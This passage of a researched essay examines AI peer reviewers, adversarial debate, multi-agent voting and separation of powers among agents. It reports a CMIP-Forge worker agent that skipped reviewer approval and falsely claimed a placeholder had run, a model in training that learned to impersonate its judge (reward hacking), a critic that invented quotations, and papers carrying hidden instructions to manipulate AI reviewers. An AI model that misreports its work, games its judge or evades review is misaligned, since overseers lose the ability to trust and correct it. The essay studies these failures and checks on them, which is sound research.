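|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
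| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7), detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

The choice of model mattered most, followed by the instructions. Two small open-weight models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. Skepthical's lead in astrophysics shrank to an insignificant 1.7 percentage points when GPT-5.5 used a shorter version of the detailed instructions, so one good model with a good prompt may achieve most of what an elaborate system does.

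Citation errors were the exception. A reviewer may have to read the source to tell whether a paper misreports it. Skepthical was required to do this, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have looked up the same papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models already seemed able to recall the literature, requiring them to look it up brought no advantage.

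False alarms are harder to interpret. Zubeldia and colleagues measured the share of objections to unaltered papers that were clearly false. In astrophysics, that share was below 9% for every reviewer except the two small models. Mathematical objections were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Even when few objections are false, the false rejection rate can be high. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven each, and only about three were clearly false. The rest were correct or at least arguable. An editor who rejected every paper with an apparently valid objection would publish almost nothing, so someone still has to decide which objections matter.

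These results aren't directly comparable with those of the human reviewers, who found three errors out of nine, because the errors were of different kinds. The *BMJ* papers had flaws in how a trial was designed and reported. Zubeldia and colleagues planted mistakes with a definite location and left out questions such as whether an experiment lacked a control group. A reviewer might catch every planted mistake, such as a swapped digit, and still approve a badly designed trial.

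### AI reviewers at real conferences

AAAI, a large AI conference, added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

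The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and reviewers, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but respondents also thought they were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, and authors were more favourable than reviewers. Among the reviewers and more senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

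Every paper had an AI review, but only 13.8% of respondents said it had changed their view of the paper. The reviews may have mostly confirmed what people already thought, or people may have discounted them.

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, made AI agents the main authors and the first reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers on a scale of 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48.

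The three models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48, but Gemini scored papers much higher than GPT-5 did, with an average of 4.23 compared with 2.30. Gemini alone would probably have passed most papers, and GPT-5 alone very few. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it might have reported only the favourable results. A separate program looked up every reference online, and 142 of the papers had at least one that it couldn't match. Another program caught two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers.

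Human experts saw only the papers that the models had already passed, not the other 174. The conference therefore gives some idea of how often the models accepted bad papers, but not of how often they rejected good ones.

A more demanding check is review by someone who has already answered the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. The reviewers rejected both. Two cases are very few, and the reviewers may have favoured their own approaches, but they knew where the difficulties were.

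### When the author can end the review

In all of these tests, the reviewers were separate from the authors. Many research systems instead put author and reviewers in the same program. *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which analyses the output of climate models, and shows what can go wrong. A worker agent reads the literature, downloads data and writes code. Two reviewer agents on different base models then examine the code, the figures and summary statistics from the run. The worker is supposed to revise its analysis until the reviewers pass it.

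Sometimes this worked well. In a study of El Niño, the worker ranked climate models by how closely the timing of their fluctuations matched the historical record. After the reviewers intervened, it recognised that the models aren't meant to reproduce that timing. It switched to a measure that ignored timing, and different models ranked highest.

In five of the seven demonstrations, however, the worker finished without the reviewers' approval. In four, it acknowledged a demand for changes but never resubmitted the corrected code. In the fifth, it sent the reviewers a placeholder and claimed in a comment that the code had run successfully. Both reviewers rejected the placeholder, and the worker went straight to its final answer. The published numbers in that case came from a real analysis earlier in the session, but no reviewer had checked it.

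A *gate* is a stage at which work stops until a checker approves it. In CMIP-Forge, the worker could finish without the reviewers, so they were not a gate, though they looked like one. A simpler program that scanned the code before it ran was a gate, at least for the most serious faults, because it could stop the code from running.

Requiring the reviewers' approval would solve this problem but could make another one worse. When both reviewers made the same false criticism, the worker sometimes introduced an error into correct code, even though it had been explicitly told to reject criticism that contradicted the statistics from the run. If approval were required, a worker that was right would have to accept the false criticism or never finish. Pantiukhin and colleagues suggest adding an arbiter agent that settles such disputes by running small experiments, but they have not built it.

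### What still works when papers are cheap?

Review before publication is useful but misses many errors. Much of the correcting depends on someone checking a claim against something its author didn't write, such as new data or a cited paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* similarly distinguishes an independent test, such as a laboratory assay or a program that checks proofs, from an AI system's verdict on its own work. Argument alone can sometimes be enough, as in the El Niño case. In CMIP-Forge, as with retracted papers, finding an error did little good unless someone acted on it.

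Peer review also depends on papers taking a long time to write, usually months. This limits how many papers reviewers have to read and gives authors a reason to look for mistakes first. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions one AI system that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 in 228 hours. AI reviewers could probably keep up with the reading, at under $1 a review. But if repeating a study requires new patients or a new laboratory experiment, agents could produce claims far faster than anyone could test them. Replication is more likely to keep up where it only requires running code, especially if the agents keep a full record of how they handled the raw data.

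Other parts of scientific error correction depend on reputation. Scientists check their rivals' results to earn credit, and a retraction hurts them because their names are on the paper. An AI agent has little reputation to lose if its operator can restart it under a new name.

MoltJournal, Törnberg's journal for AI agents, tries to replace both supports with rules. Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and spend them to submit papers. Papers that need more evaluation require more credits. Submitting therefore takes work even when writing takes almost none. In line with his principles, operators are responsible for their agents, and reviewers come from a mix of operators and model families. The journal also records which model produced each contribution. Its rules treat the current standing of a paper's claims as separate from the paper's publication, and later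 criticism can lower that standing. They also link each correction to the work that relied on the disputed finding.

Törnberg warns that operators might farm credits with superficial reviews or collude to approve each other's papers, and that the credits could keep newcomers out. He suggests that other members review the reviews, but he reports no trial of any of these rules. Elsewhere, mixing model families gave Agents4Science reviewers with very different standards, but it didn't stop CMIP-Forge's two reviewers from making the same false criticism. It is unknown whether credits lead to careful reviewing. Törnberg proposes comparing the rules on papers with known errors, which Zubeldia and colleagues have now made available. Such a trial should also record whether agents stop relying on a claim after its standing falls, since human authors often don't.

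## Does argument between opposed parties bring out the truth?

Scientists can ignore a rival's paper, but a defence lawyer has to attack the prosecution's case. In the *adversarial* procedure of English and American courts, each side gathers its own evidence, calls its own witnesses and cross-examines the other side's. The judge mainly keeps order, and then the judge or a jury decides on the basis of what the two sides have presented. In the *inquisitorial* procedure of countries such as France and the Netherlands, officials have a duty to look for evidence both for and against the suspect. The trial judge reads their file in advance and does much of the questioning. (Real systems mix the two, and Dutch defendants have lawyers as well.)

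The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that someone who investigates alone tends to settle on a theory early and interpret the remaining evidence according to it, while opposed lawyers keep both theories open for longer. But lawyers hide the weak points of their own cases, so a judge who hears only from them may not learn the truth. Two economic models describe conditions under which she will.

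### Why partisan evidence might be enough

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker can rely on people who want to influence her. Sometimes she can learn the truth from only one of them. Suppose a car seller has an inspection report with a grade from 1 to 5, which he can withhold but not alter. A buyer who knows the report exists will treat silence as bad news. Sellers with a 5 therefore show their reports, so silence means a 4 or lower. Sellers with a 4 then show theirs, and so on down the scale.

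This works only if the buyer knows which reports exist, knows what the seller wants and thinks through what silence means. A juror who has never heard of a document can't be suspicious of its absence. Competition can make up for such a juror's ignorance, on three premises:

1. Between them, the parties know the relevant facts.
2. They can withhold evidence but can't fake it, because the judge can verify what they show her.
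3. Their interests are opposed enough that, whenever she is about to decide wrongly, at least one party would gain from the decision that the full facts support.

That party will then produce the missing evidence, so the judge doesn't need to know what to ask for. Competition is not enough without the third premise. Two dealers who sell the same model of car compete, but neither will mention that its brakes are faulty.

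Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider who will do the work of finding them. Imagine a company that will expand a factory, close it or leave it alone. Their argument for hiring two advocates rests on these premises:

1. Searching takes effort, and the company can't see how much effort anyone makes.
2. The company can make pay depend on its final decision, but not on what the searcher found.
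3. Evidence for expansion and evidence for closure cancel out, so if both turn up, the company leaves the factory alone.

Suppose a company must decide whether to expand a factory, close it or leave it alone. It can't pay a neutral investigator a bonus for leaving the factory alone, because he could earn that by doing nothing, so it pays him one if it expands or closes the factory. But once he has found evidence for expansion, evidence for closure would lead the company to leave the factory alone, and he would lose his bonus. He therefore has reason to stop looking for such evidence or to hide it. An advocate for closure, who is paid only if the factory closes, has reason to find that evidence and present it.

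In a simplified version, each search costs effort worth $K$ and succeeds with probability $x$. If the neutral investigator plans both searches, exactly one succeeds with probability $2x(1-x)$, compared with $x$ if he plans only one. The second search therefore adds only $x(1-2x)$ to his chance of a bonus. Working out the bonus that makes it worthwhile, his expected pay must be at least

$$2K\,\frac{1-x}{1-2x}$$

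while two advocates cost $2K$ between them. If each search has a 30% chance of success, the neutral investigator costs $3.5K$, or 75% more than the advocates. If the chance is 50% or higher, no bonus will persuade him to plan both.

The second premise matters because a company that could pay for each piece of evidence might do well with a neutral investigator. However, *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to such contracts and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. This may be because someone who already wants one side to win needs less pay to work for it.

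### Poor parties, forged evidence and shared secrets

Suppose good evidence exists on both sides of a case, but the richer side has a 90% chance of finding its evidence and the poorer side only 30%. The judge will see evidence from both sides 27% of the time and from the richer side alone 63% of the time. She could allow for the imbalance, but then she would also be too generous to poor parties who have no case.

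Forgery undermines the premise that the judge can verify the evidence she sees. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico argues that a legal system can still deter bad conduct with evidence that people can fake, provided that producing it costs more for those who behaved badly. But deterrence is a different aim from finding out what happened, which has no direct role in his model.

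Opposition still has some value when the judge can't verify anything. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies experts who know all the facts and advise a decision-maker who can't check what they say. A single biased expert withholds a lot of information. Adding a second expert helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but not if they are biased in the same direction. Allowing rebuttals can help further.

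Opposed parties can also share an interest in hiding something. If two members of a price-fixing cartel sue each other over a delivery, neither will tell the court about the cartel. Guilty pleas, which produce most American convictions, are a milder case, because they let both the prosecutor and the defendant avoid a trial where the evidence would have been tested.

Experiments have supported part of the case for advocates. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had law students act as lawyers and buy facts about a dispute. Those whose clients had the weaker case searched harder under adversarial rules, which fits the idea that partisanship motivates search, but their extra searching made the evidence look more evenly balanced than it was. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) compared how often adversarial and inquisitorial questioning exposed a hidden fact. Adversarial questioning did better when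 the opposing party had a hint of the fact, and inquisitorial questioning did better when only the party hiding it knew anything about it.

### How often do courts convict the innocent?

The best-known estimate of wrongful convictions concerns death sentences in the United States. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) found that 117 of 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, or 1.6%, had been exonerated. But lawyers and courts examine a case most closely while the prisoner still faces execution, and that attention largely stops for the many prisoners whose sentences are reduced to life. The researchers therefore estimated that at least 4.1% would be exonerated if all of them remained under sentence of death indefinitely. Both sides had an unusual amount at stake in these trials, and the rate for lesser crimes could be higher or lower.

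Exonerations also give some idea of what goes wrong. Of 144 cases in *European exonerations*, 35.4% involved a false confession, 33.3% perjury or a false accusation, and about a quarter false or misleading forensic evidence. In each of these, a court accepted false or misleading evidence, so the premise that evidence is verifiable failed. A false confession is especially hard to detect because it comes from the person with the most reason to deny the charge.

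*Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* lists 15 exonerations in the Netherlands, 7 of which involved false confessions. The Dutch system is inquisitorial, so inquisitorial procedure clearly doesn't prevent wrongful convictions. But we can't tell from exoneration counts whether it leads to fewer mistakes than adversarial procedure, because a country with few exonerations may have made few errors or found few of them. Appeals in the United States don't reliably uncover undiscovered wrongful convictions either. According to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*, they mostly concern procedural errors and rarely exonerate anyone.

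### Biased speakers and fairer listeners

Courts rely on lawyers to argue for one side, but most people argue that way without being hired to. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and for judging their attempts to persuade us. When people produce arguments, they look for support for what they already think and stop at the first reason that seems good enough. They are more demanding with other people's arguments because they don't want to be misled. On this view, a group that disagrees can divide the work, with each member finding arguments for one side and everyone else filtering out the bad ones.

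Trouche and colleagues (2016) asked people to justify their answers to logic problems, and later showed some of them their own argument as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer was wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence about human listeners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar technology. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading the debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas questioning a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer left it roughly unchanged.

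An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A majority vote of several judges after the debate was right 62.5% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

### Can debate help a weaker judge?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two models argue for different answers, a human or a weaker model picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The proposal relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters can narrow the dispute to a single step that she can check. In theory, a judge limited to quick computations can settle questions with short proofs (the class NP) by reading one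 side's proof. With two perfect debaters, she can settle questions in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes finding the winner of many long games.

Their experiment was far simpler. A judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them, much as Milgrom and Roberts assume that interested parties can withhold information but not falsify it.

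Later experiments often compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate. But the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which may have made debate look better than it is.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided this problem by letting a model defend its own solution to a programming or logic puzzle. In the debate condition, the same model also acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. In three of five pairings of model and judge, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting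 fewer wrong solutions, while how often it rejected right ones hardly changed.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge also checked less for itself. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It apparently summarised the criticism as if it were testimony, a slackening similar to the one Sagan feared among guards.

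Rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing. A single critique did help, but the critic didn't have to oppose anything, so the result is better evidence for adding a good checker than for adversarial argument.

The case for real opposition is stronger in training. A model that learns from an AI judge's verdicts may learn to fool the judge, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems, using a weaker AI model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic. By the time training was 30% complete, it did so about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

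In the debate version, a critic received a reward of $1-r$ whenever the solver received $r$. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because most tasks that need an AI judge have no answer key to show when training should stop.

The critic learned to fool the judge too. Before the researchers limited how much it could write, it won almost every debate by writing more. When they weakened the judge, it invented quotations from the solution, a forgery in the sense discussed above. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Rebuttals can therefore help in training, even though they made no difference to Elasky and colleagues' finished models.

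How well debate works also depends on which AI is judging. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading a debate, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Debate or a vote?

Researchers also use "debate" for a different procedure, with no judge and no assigned sides. Several agents answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. They could also skip the discussion and vote on their first answers, which would take less compute.

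*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks. Five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% with an immediate vote and at most 73.8% with debate, while one copy alone averaged 72.1%. Five copies of Llama3.1-8B averaged 72.4% with an immediate vote and at most 69.9% with debate, while one copy alone averaged 62.0%. Most of the improvement over a single copy came from having several answers.

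Their theory explains why talking might add nothing. Suppose an agent's belief in the right answer is $p$, with total weight $S$ behind its beliefs. It reads $n$ answers and adds one unit of weight to each answer for every agent that gave it. If those agents are right with average probability $\bar p$, its expected belief afterwards is

$$\frac{S\,p + n\,\bar p}{S+n}$$

When $\bar p = p$, as with identical agents, this is just $p$. A debate can make a particular agent more or less accurate, but on average the changes cancel out. (Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.)

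The crucial assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If agents can tell good arguments from bad ones, even slightly, their belief in the right answer should rise. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives such a rise by adding each agent's own critique to the model, and argues that training can supply this critique. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets a similar result from confidence scores that are higher for right answers. At least one agent also has to start with the right answer, and *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that gains depended on the supply of correct initial proposals.

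Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to separate the effect of seeing other agents' answers from that of thinking again. They gave 4,900 questions to five copies of GPT-4o. Where the copies disagreed, 37% of answers changed when each copy reconsidered without seeing the others. Across all the questions, a vote among the copies was right 76.2% of the time before they reconsidered and 77.35% after they did so alone. Reading the others' full reasoning also led to 77.35%, but used 57% more text than reconsidering alone. GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards, and multiple-choice questions leave little room for argument, but anyone who claims a benefit from debate should at least compare it with voting and reconsidering alone.

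### Giving in to the majority

Debate can also lead agents to abandon a correct answer. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, agents that had kept their answer after reconsidering it switched to another agent's answer 29.3% of the time once they could see each other's choices. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Requiring agreement makes this worse. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judges, discuss a debate until they reached a consensus, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the majority. Even when they didn't have to agree, lone correct judges gave in more often than lone incorrect ones (25.8% against 17.7%). Panels of different models reversed this pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy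 of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. So mixing models may help agents keep right answers, in addition to any effect on correlated errors.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) suggests that one reason agents give in to others is training on human ratings, which can penalise disagreement. But an agent that gives in may still have the information behind its earlier answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents questions such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer. Depending on the model, between 8% and 90% of agents gave in. The researchers then examined the models' internal activity for the unstated middle step, in this case Spain. In three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented it clearly more often than an unrelated entity.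 A unanimous vote may therefore hide evidence that a judge would want.

### Can an instruction make an agent stubborn?

An AI agent may have no reason to argue its side beyond a line in its instructions, whereas a human advocate usually has a client, a fee and a reputation to defend. Carro and colleagues gave the two copies of Claude in their debates an extra rule to argue consistently from opposed general positions, because otherwise the copies might have drifted towards the same view in different words. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes a model whose disagreement was purely verbal. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more like a "Skeptic", it began to disagree politely with a user's philosophical opinion, but its recorded choice between two answers stayed the same.

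Seeing its own earlier answer may do more than a personality to keep an agent from giving in. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in rose from 8% to 89%. An operator could therefore ask each agent to commit to an answer in writing and keep that answer in the agent's view, though this would protect wrong answers as well as right ones.

Two copies of a model can behave as opponents if their rewards are opposed. Kenton and colleagues used one model with shared parameters as both solver and critic throughout training. They told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the best case against every solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, whichever instruction they had, because both kinds received more reward when the solver lost.

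Outside training, whether agents have opposed interests depends on how the operator scores their work. If an author agent and a reviewer agent both get credit when a task is finished, both do better when the reviewer approves the work. Milgrom and Roberts' third premise then fails, even if the operator tells the reviewer to be ruthless.

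## Does dividing powers among agents keep any one of them in check?

Even a reviewer with good reason to object changes nothing if it can't stop the work. The people who wrote the American constitution faced a similar problem. They divided power between a legislature, a president and the courts, but doubted that written limits alone would stop one branch from taking the others' powers. James Madison explained in *The Federalist 51* (1788) what else was needed.

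### Means and motives

Madison thought that the people who run each branch need "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. Suppose Congress passes a bill that would take away some of the president's powers. The president can veto it, and he will want to because it would weaken him, so the check can work even if he cares nothing for the constitution.

The check fails if an agent lacks either the means or the motive to stop another. In CMIP-Forge, the reviewers objected to the worker's code but had no means to stop it from finishing. A reviewer agent that can block a release but scores points only when the release goes out has no motive to block it.

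Madison also wanted the branches to be independent of each other, with members of one branch having as little say as possible in choosing the members of another or setting their pay. If the legislature controlled a judge's salary, he thought, the judge's independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". He was less strict about how judges are chosen, partly because the job requires special qualifications and partly because judges hold office permanently, so they soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

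One AI agent can have power over another without paying it a salary, by writing its instructions, choosing its base model or scoring its work. A planner agent that writes its reviewer's prompt is a bit like a president who picks his own judges and can replace them after every ruling.

Branches of government with separate powers can still answer to the same superior. Madison considered dependence on the people the main control on government, and the separation of powers an additional precaution. By the same logic, agents with separate powers can all answer to one operator, provided they can't appoint, reward or rewrite each other. This protects the operator from the agents but doesn't limit the operator's own power.

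### When two agents count as one

Adding an agent does not necessarily divide power. If an operator adds a second payment agent and either can pay alone, two agents could now send money to the wrong place. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a framework for analysing which members of an agent system can do what, contrasts this with requiring both agents for each payment, which raises the number that must act together from one to two.

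Even then, the number may be smaller in practice than on paper. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that formal separation can turn into self-approval when agents can approve one another's requests.

American government may have a similar weakness. Madison expected politicians to defend the branch they belong to. *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that they mostly defend their party instead. The Law School Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarises their thesis that the central competition in government is between parties, not branches. Congress has a strong motive to resist the president when different parties control the two branches, but when one party controls both, Congress loses much of that motive even though it keeps its powers. The Constitutionalist's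 *Separation of Powers?* (2021) adds that when members of Congress resist only presidents of the other party, it is the parties that are checking each other.

A shared base model might link agents in separate roles the way a political party links officials in separate branches of government. A collective could have a planner, a reviewer and an executor, each with its own instructions and permissions, all running on the same model. The reviewer might then check the planner much less than their separate roles suggest.

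A reviewer that is a copy of the planner may fail to check it, much as a senator may protect a president of her own party, but this is only a hypothesis, and the causes would partly differ. The senator often knows what the president has done, while the reviewer may not see the planner's fault because their errors are correlated. The reviewer might also favour the planner's work because its style is familiar, which is closer to party loyalty.

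Researchers could test this by planting the same violations in a planner's work, such as a step that sends a restricted file outside the organisation, for two reviewers with the same role and permissions. One reviewer would use the planner's base model and the other a different model of similar accuracy. If reviewers that share the planner's model accept more violations, that would support the hypothesis. The researchers could also ask each reviewer to list the faults it sees before giving a verdict. A reviewer that lists the violation but still approves the work is behaving like a loyal party member, while one that never lists it has probably missed it.

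### Seven governments as workflows

In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) turned seven historical governments into workflows for AI agents and compared them with a single agent working alone. They ran each design on MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same model for every agent in a run.

There were two sets of tasks. PinchBench has 23 fairly short ones that require tools, such as managing a calendar or drafting an email. ClaweBench has 104 longer tasks with many steps. Partly successful work could earn partial credit. The table gives average scores as percentages, in the order MiniMax, Kimi, Gemini.

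| Design | How it works | PinchBench | ClaweBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 31.1 / 21.7 / 63.8 | 45.0 / 47.3 / 20.0 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain of command with an observer | 79.5 / 30.2 / 65.3 | 49.8 / 55.0 / 25.4 |
| Soviet Union | Chain of command | 61.6 / 8.7 / 63.4 | 47.1 / 55.5 / 23.6 |
| Mongol Empire | Chain of command | 59.3 / 67.3 / 46.3 | 46.7 / 51.4 / 23.6 |
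| Tang China | One gate, which returns rejected plans | 88.2 / 21.6 / 27.2 | 44.9 / 49.5 / 21.9 |
| "US Federal" | Five gates, each of which can end the task | 43.0 / 13.0 / 51.1 | 37.9 / 51.5 / 15.7 |
| Edo Japan | Four domains work in parallel, with an observer | 83.7 / 12.3 / 87.7 | 42.6 / 47.8 / 16.7 |
| Athens | Seven voters decide by majority | 68.4 / 12.9 / 57.9 | 42.5 / 49.8 / 15.9 |

In the Tang design, a planner agent drafts a plan, and a gatekeeper agent either approves it or sends it back for revision. Six "ministry" agents then carry out the approved plan in parallel. Of the eight designs, this one did best on MiniMax, where no task scored zero, but worst on Gemini.

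On Kimi, the planner and gatekeeper got stuck. The planner kept revising its plan and the gatekeeper kept rejecting it, up to 15 times in a row. The software stopped each task after 32 steps, and in 18 of the 23 tasks the gatekeeper had not approved anything by then. Fei and colleagues call this a *gate loop*. If a model can't write a plan that meets the gatekeeper's criteria, each rejection uses up steps without improving the plan.

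The loop was mostly a waste of effort. Kimi scored 21.7% working alone and 21.6% in the Tang design. By the reported averages, both arrangements earned nearly full marks on five tasks and nothing on the other 18, but the Tang design processed about 22 times as much text. Some of the rejected plans may have been bad, but Kimi was capable of much more, since it scored 67.3% in the Mongol design, which had no gate.

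A gate loop can't explain the low score on Gemini. Fifteen tasks scored zero there, and they would have taken 480 steps if they had all run to the limit, but the design took only about 129 steps over all 23 tasks. Fei and colleagues offer no separate explanation, so it isn't clear that the gate was to blame.

An operator could break a loop by forcing an approval after a fixed number of rejections, which the researchers' software offers as an option. But a planner could then get a bad plan approved by resubmitting it enough times. Another feature pauses the work and asks a person, which seems safer but takes up human time. The Tang design also allowed an override in the emperor's name, but it evidently didn't save the tasks on Kimi.

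### Five vetoes

The "US Federal" design had five gates, and a rejection at any of them ended the task, so it couldn't loop. But on MiniMax, 12 of the 23 PinchBench tasks scored zero. Judging by the reported average, the other 11 scored about 90% on average, so the design did well on work that passed every gate.

Five gates can stop a lot of work even if each one is fairly lenient. If all the work were good and the gates erred independently, each gate would have to reject only about 14% of what reached it for 12 of 23 tasks to fail. As in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies, every extra approval adds false rejections, and here the workers had no second chance.

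Under the real constitution, a president who vetoes a bill sends it back to Congress with his objections, and Congress can change it or override him with a two-thirds majority. Madison doubted that even one absolute veto would be safe or sufficient. He thought a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The low scores are therefore evidence about five absolute vetoes in a row, and only weak evidence about how the American system would work among agents.

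### How much can the experiment tell us?

On the longer tasks, the choice of design made much less difference. The best and worst designs were about 8 to 12 points apart on each model, compared with about 57 to 61 points on PinchBench. For MiniMax, the PinchBench gap is between the Tang design and the single agent, and the gap among the seven governments was 45 points. A chain of command with no gate came first on ClaweBench on all three models, and the Tang design did about as well as a single agent.

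The Qin-Han design was the most consistent, finishing in the top three for every model on both sets of tasks. It had no gate, but an observer read the record after each step and could issue a warning or force a decision. Using an observer might be a better way to check agents than making all work wait for approval. However, the experiment didn't run the same chain without the observer, and the Edo design, which also had an observer, did poorly on the longer tasks.

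Fei and colleagues describe the form of government as the only thing that varied, but the designs also differed in the number of agents and in the prompts that gave each agent its role. They ran each combination of design, model and task set only once. On PinchBench, a single task is worth more than four points, so some of the middle rankings could easily change in a second run. The fall from 88.2% to 27.2% is probably too large to be due to chance.

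The experiment also measured success at tasks, whereas Madison worried that one branch would take over the powers of another. None of the tasks was built to test whether an agent could exceed its powers, so a design could score 88.2% without restraining a planner whose values had drifted, as long as the calendar entries were correct. Abdullah X's experiment with the restricted file comes closer to testing Madison's argument, because the agent in that experiment scored higher if it broke the rules.

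The results on Kimi count against a simple version of the comparison with parties. The planner and the gatekeeper ran on the same model, yet the gatekeeper kept rejecting the plans, so a shared base model evidently doesn't always make an agent approve its copy's work. But frequent rejections don't show that the gatekeeper could tell good plans from bad ones, and no run mixed models, so the main hypothesis remains untested.

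### Barriers that an agent can't ignore

Powers can also differ in what each member is able to see. Waites built a writing system on this principle, in which three agents do the central work:

- The *Composer* drafts a text from a set of source documents.
- The *Corroborator* sees the draft and the sources, and rejects the draft if the sources don't support all its claims.
- The *Critic* sees the draft and the assignment but not the sources. It scores the draft from 0 to 100, and anything below 85 goes back to the Composer.

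The Critic works without the sources because a reader who knows them may not notice that the draft leaves out a step in the argument.

Human organisations use similar barriers. A bank may forbid its advisers to share information with its traders, and some journals hide authors' names from reviewers. But an adviser can still talk to a trader, and a reviewer can often guess who wrote a paper, so the organisation has to rely on training, monitoring and penalties. In Waites's system, the software gives the Critic no function for retrieving the sources. The Critic can't open them even if another agent persuades it to try, so the barrier doesn't depend on its good behaviour.

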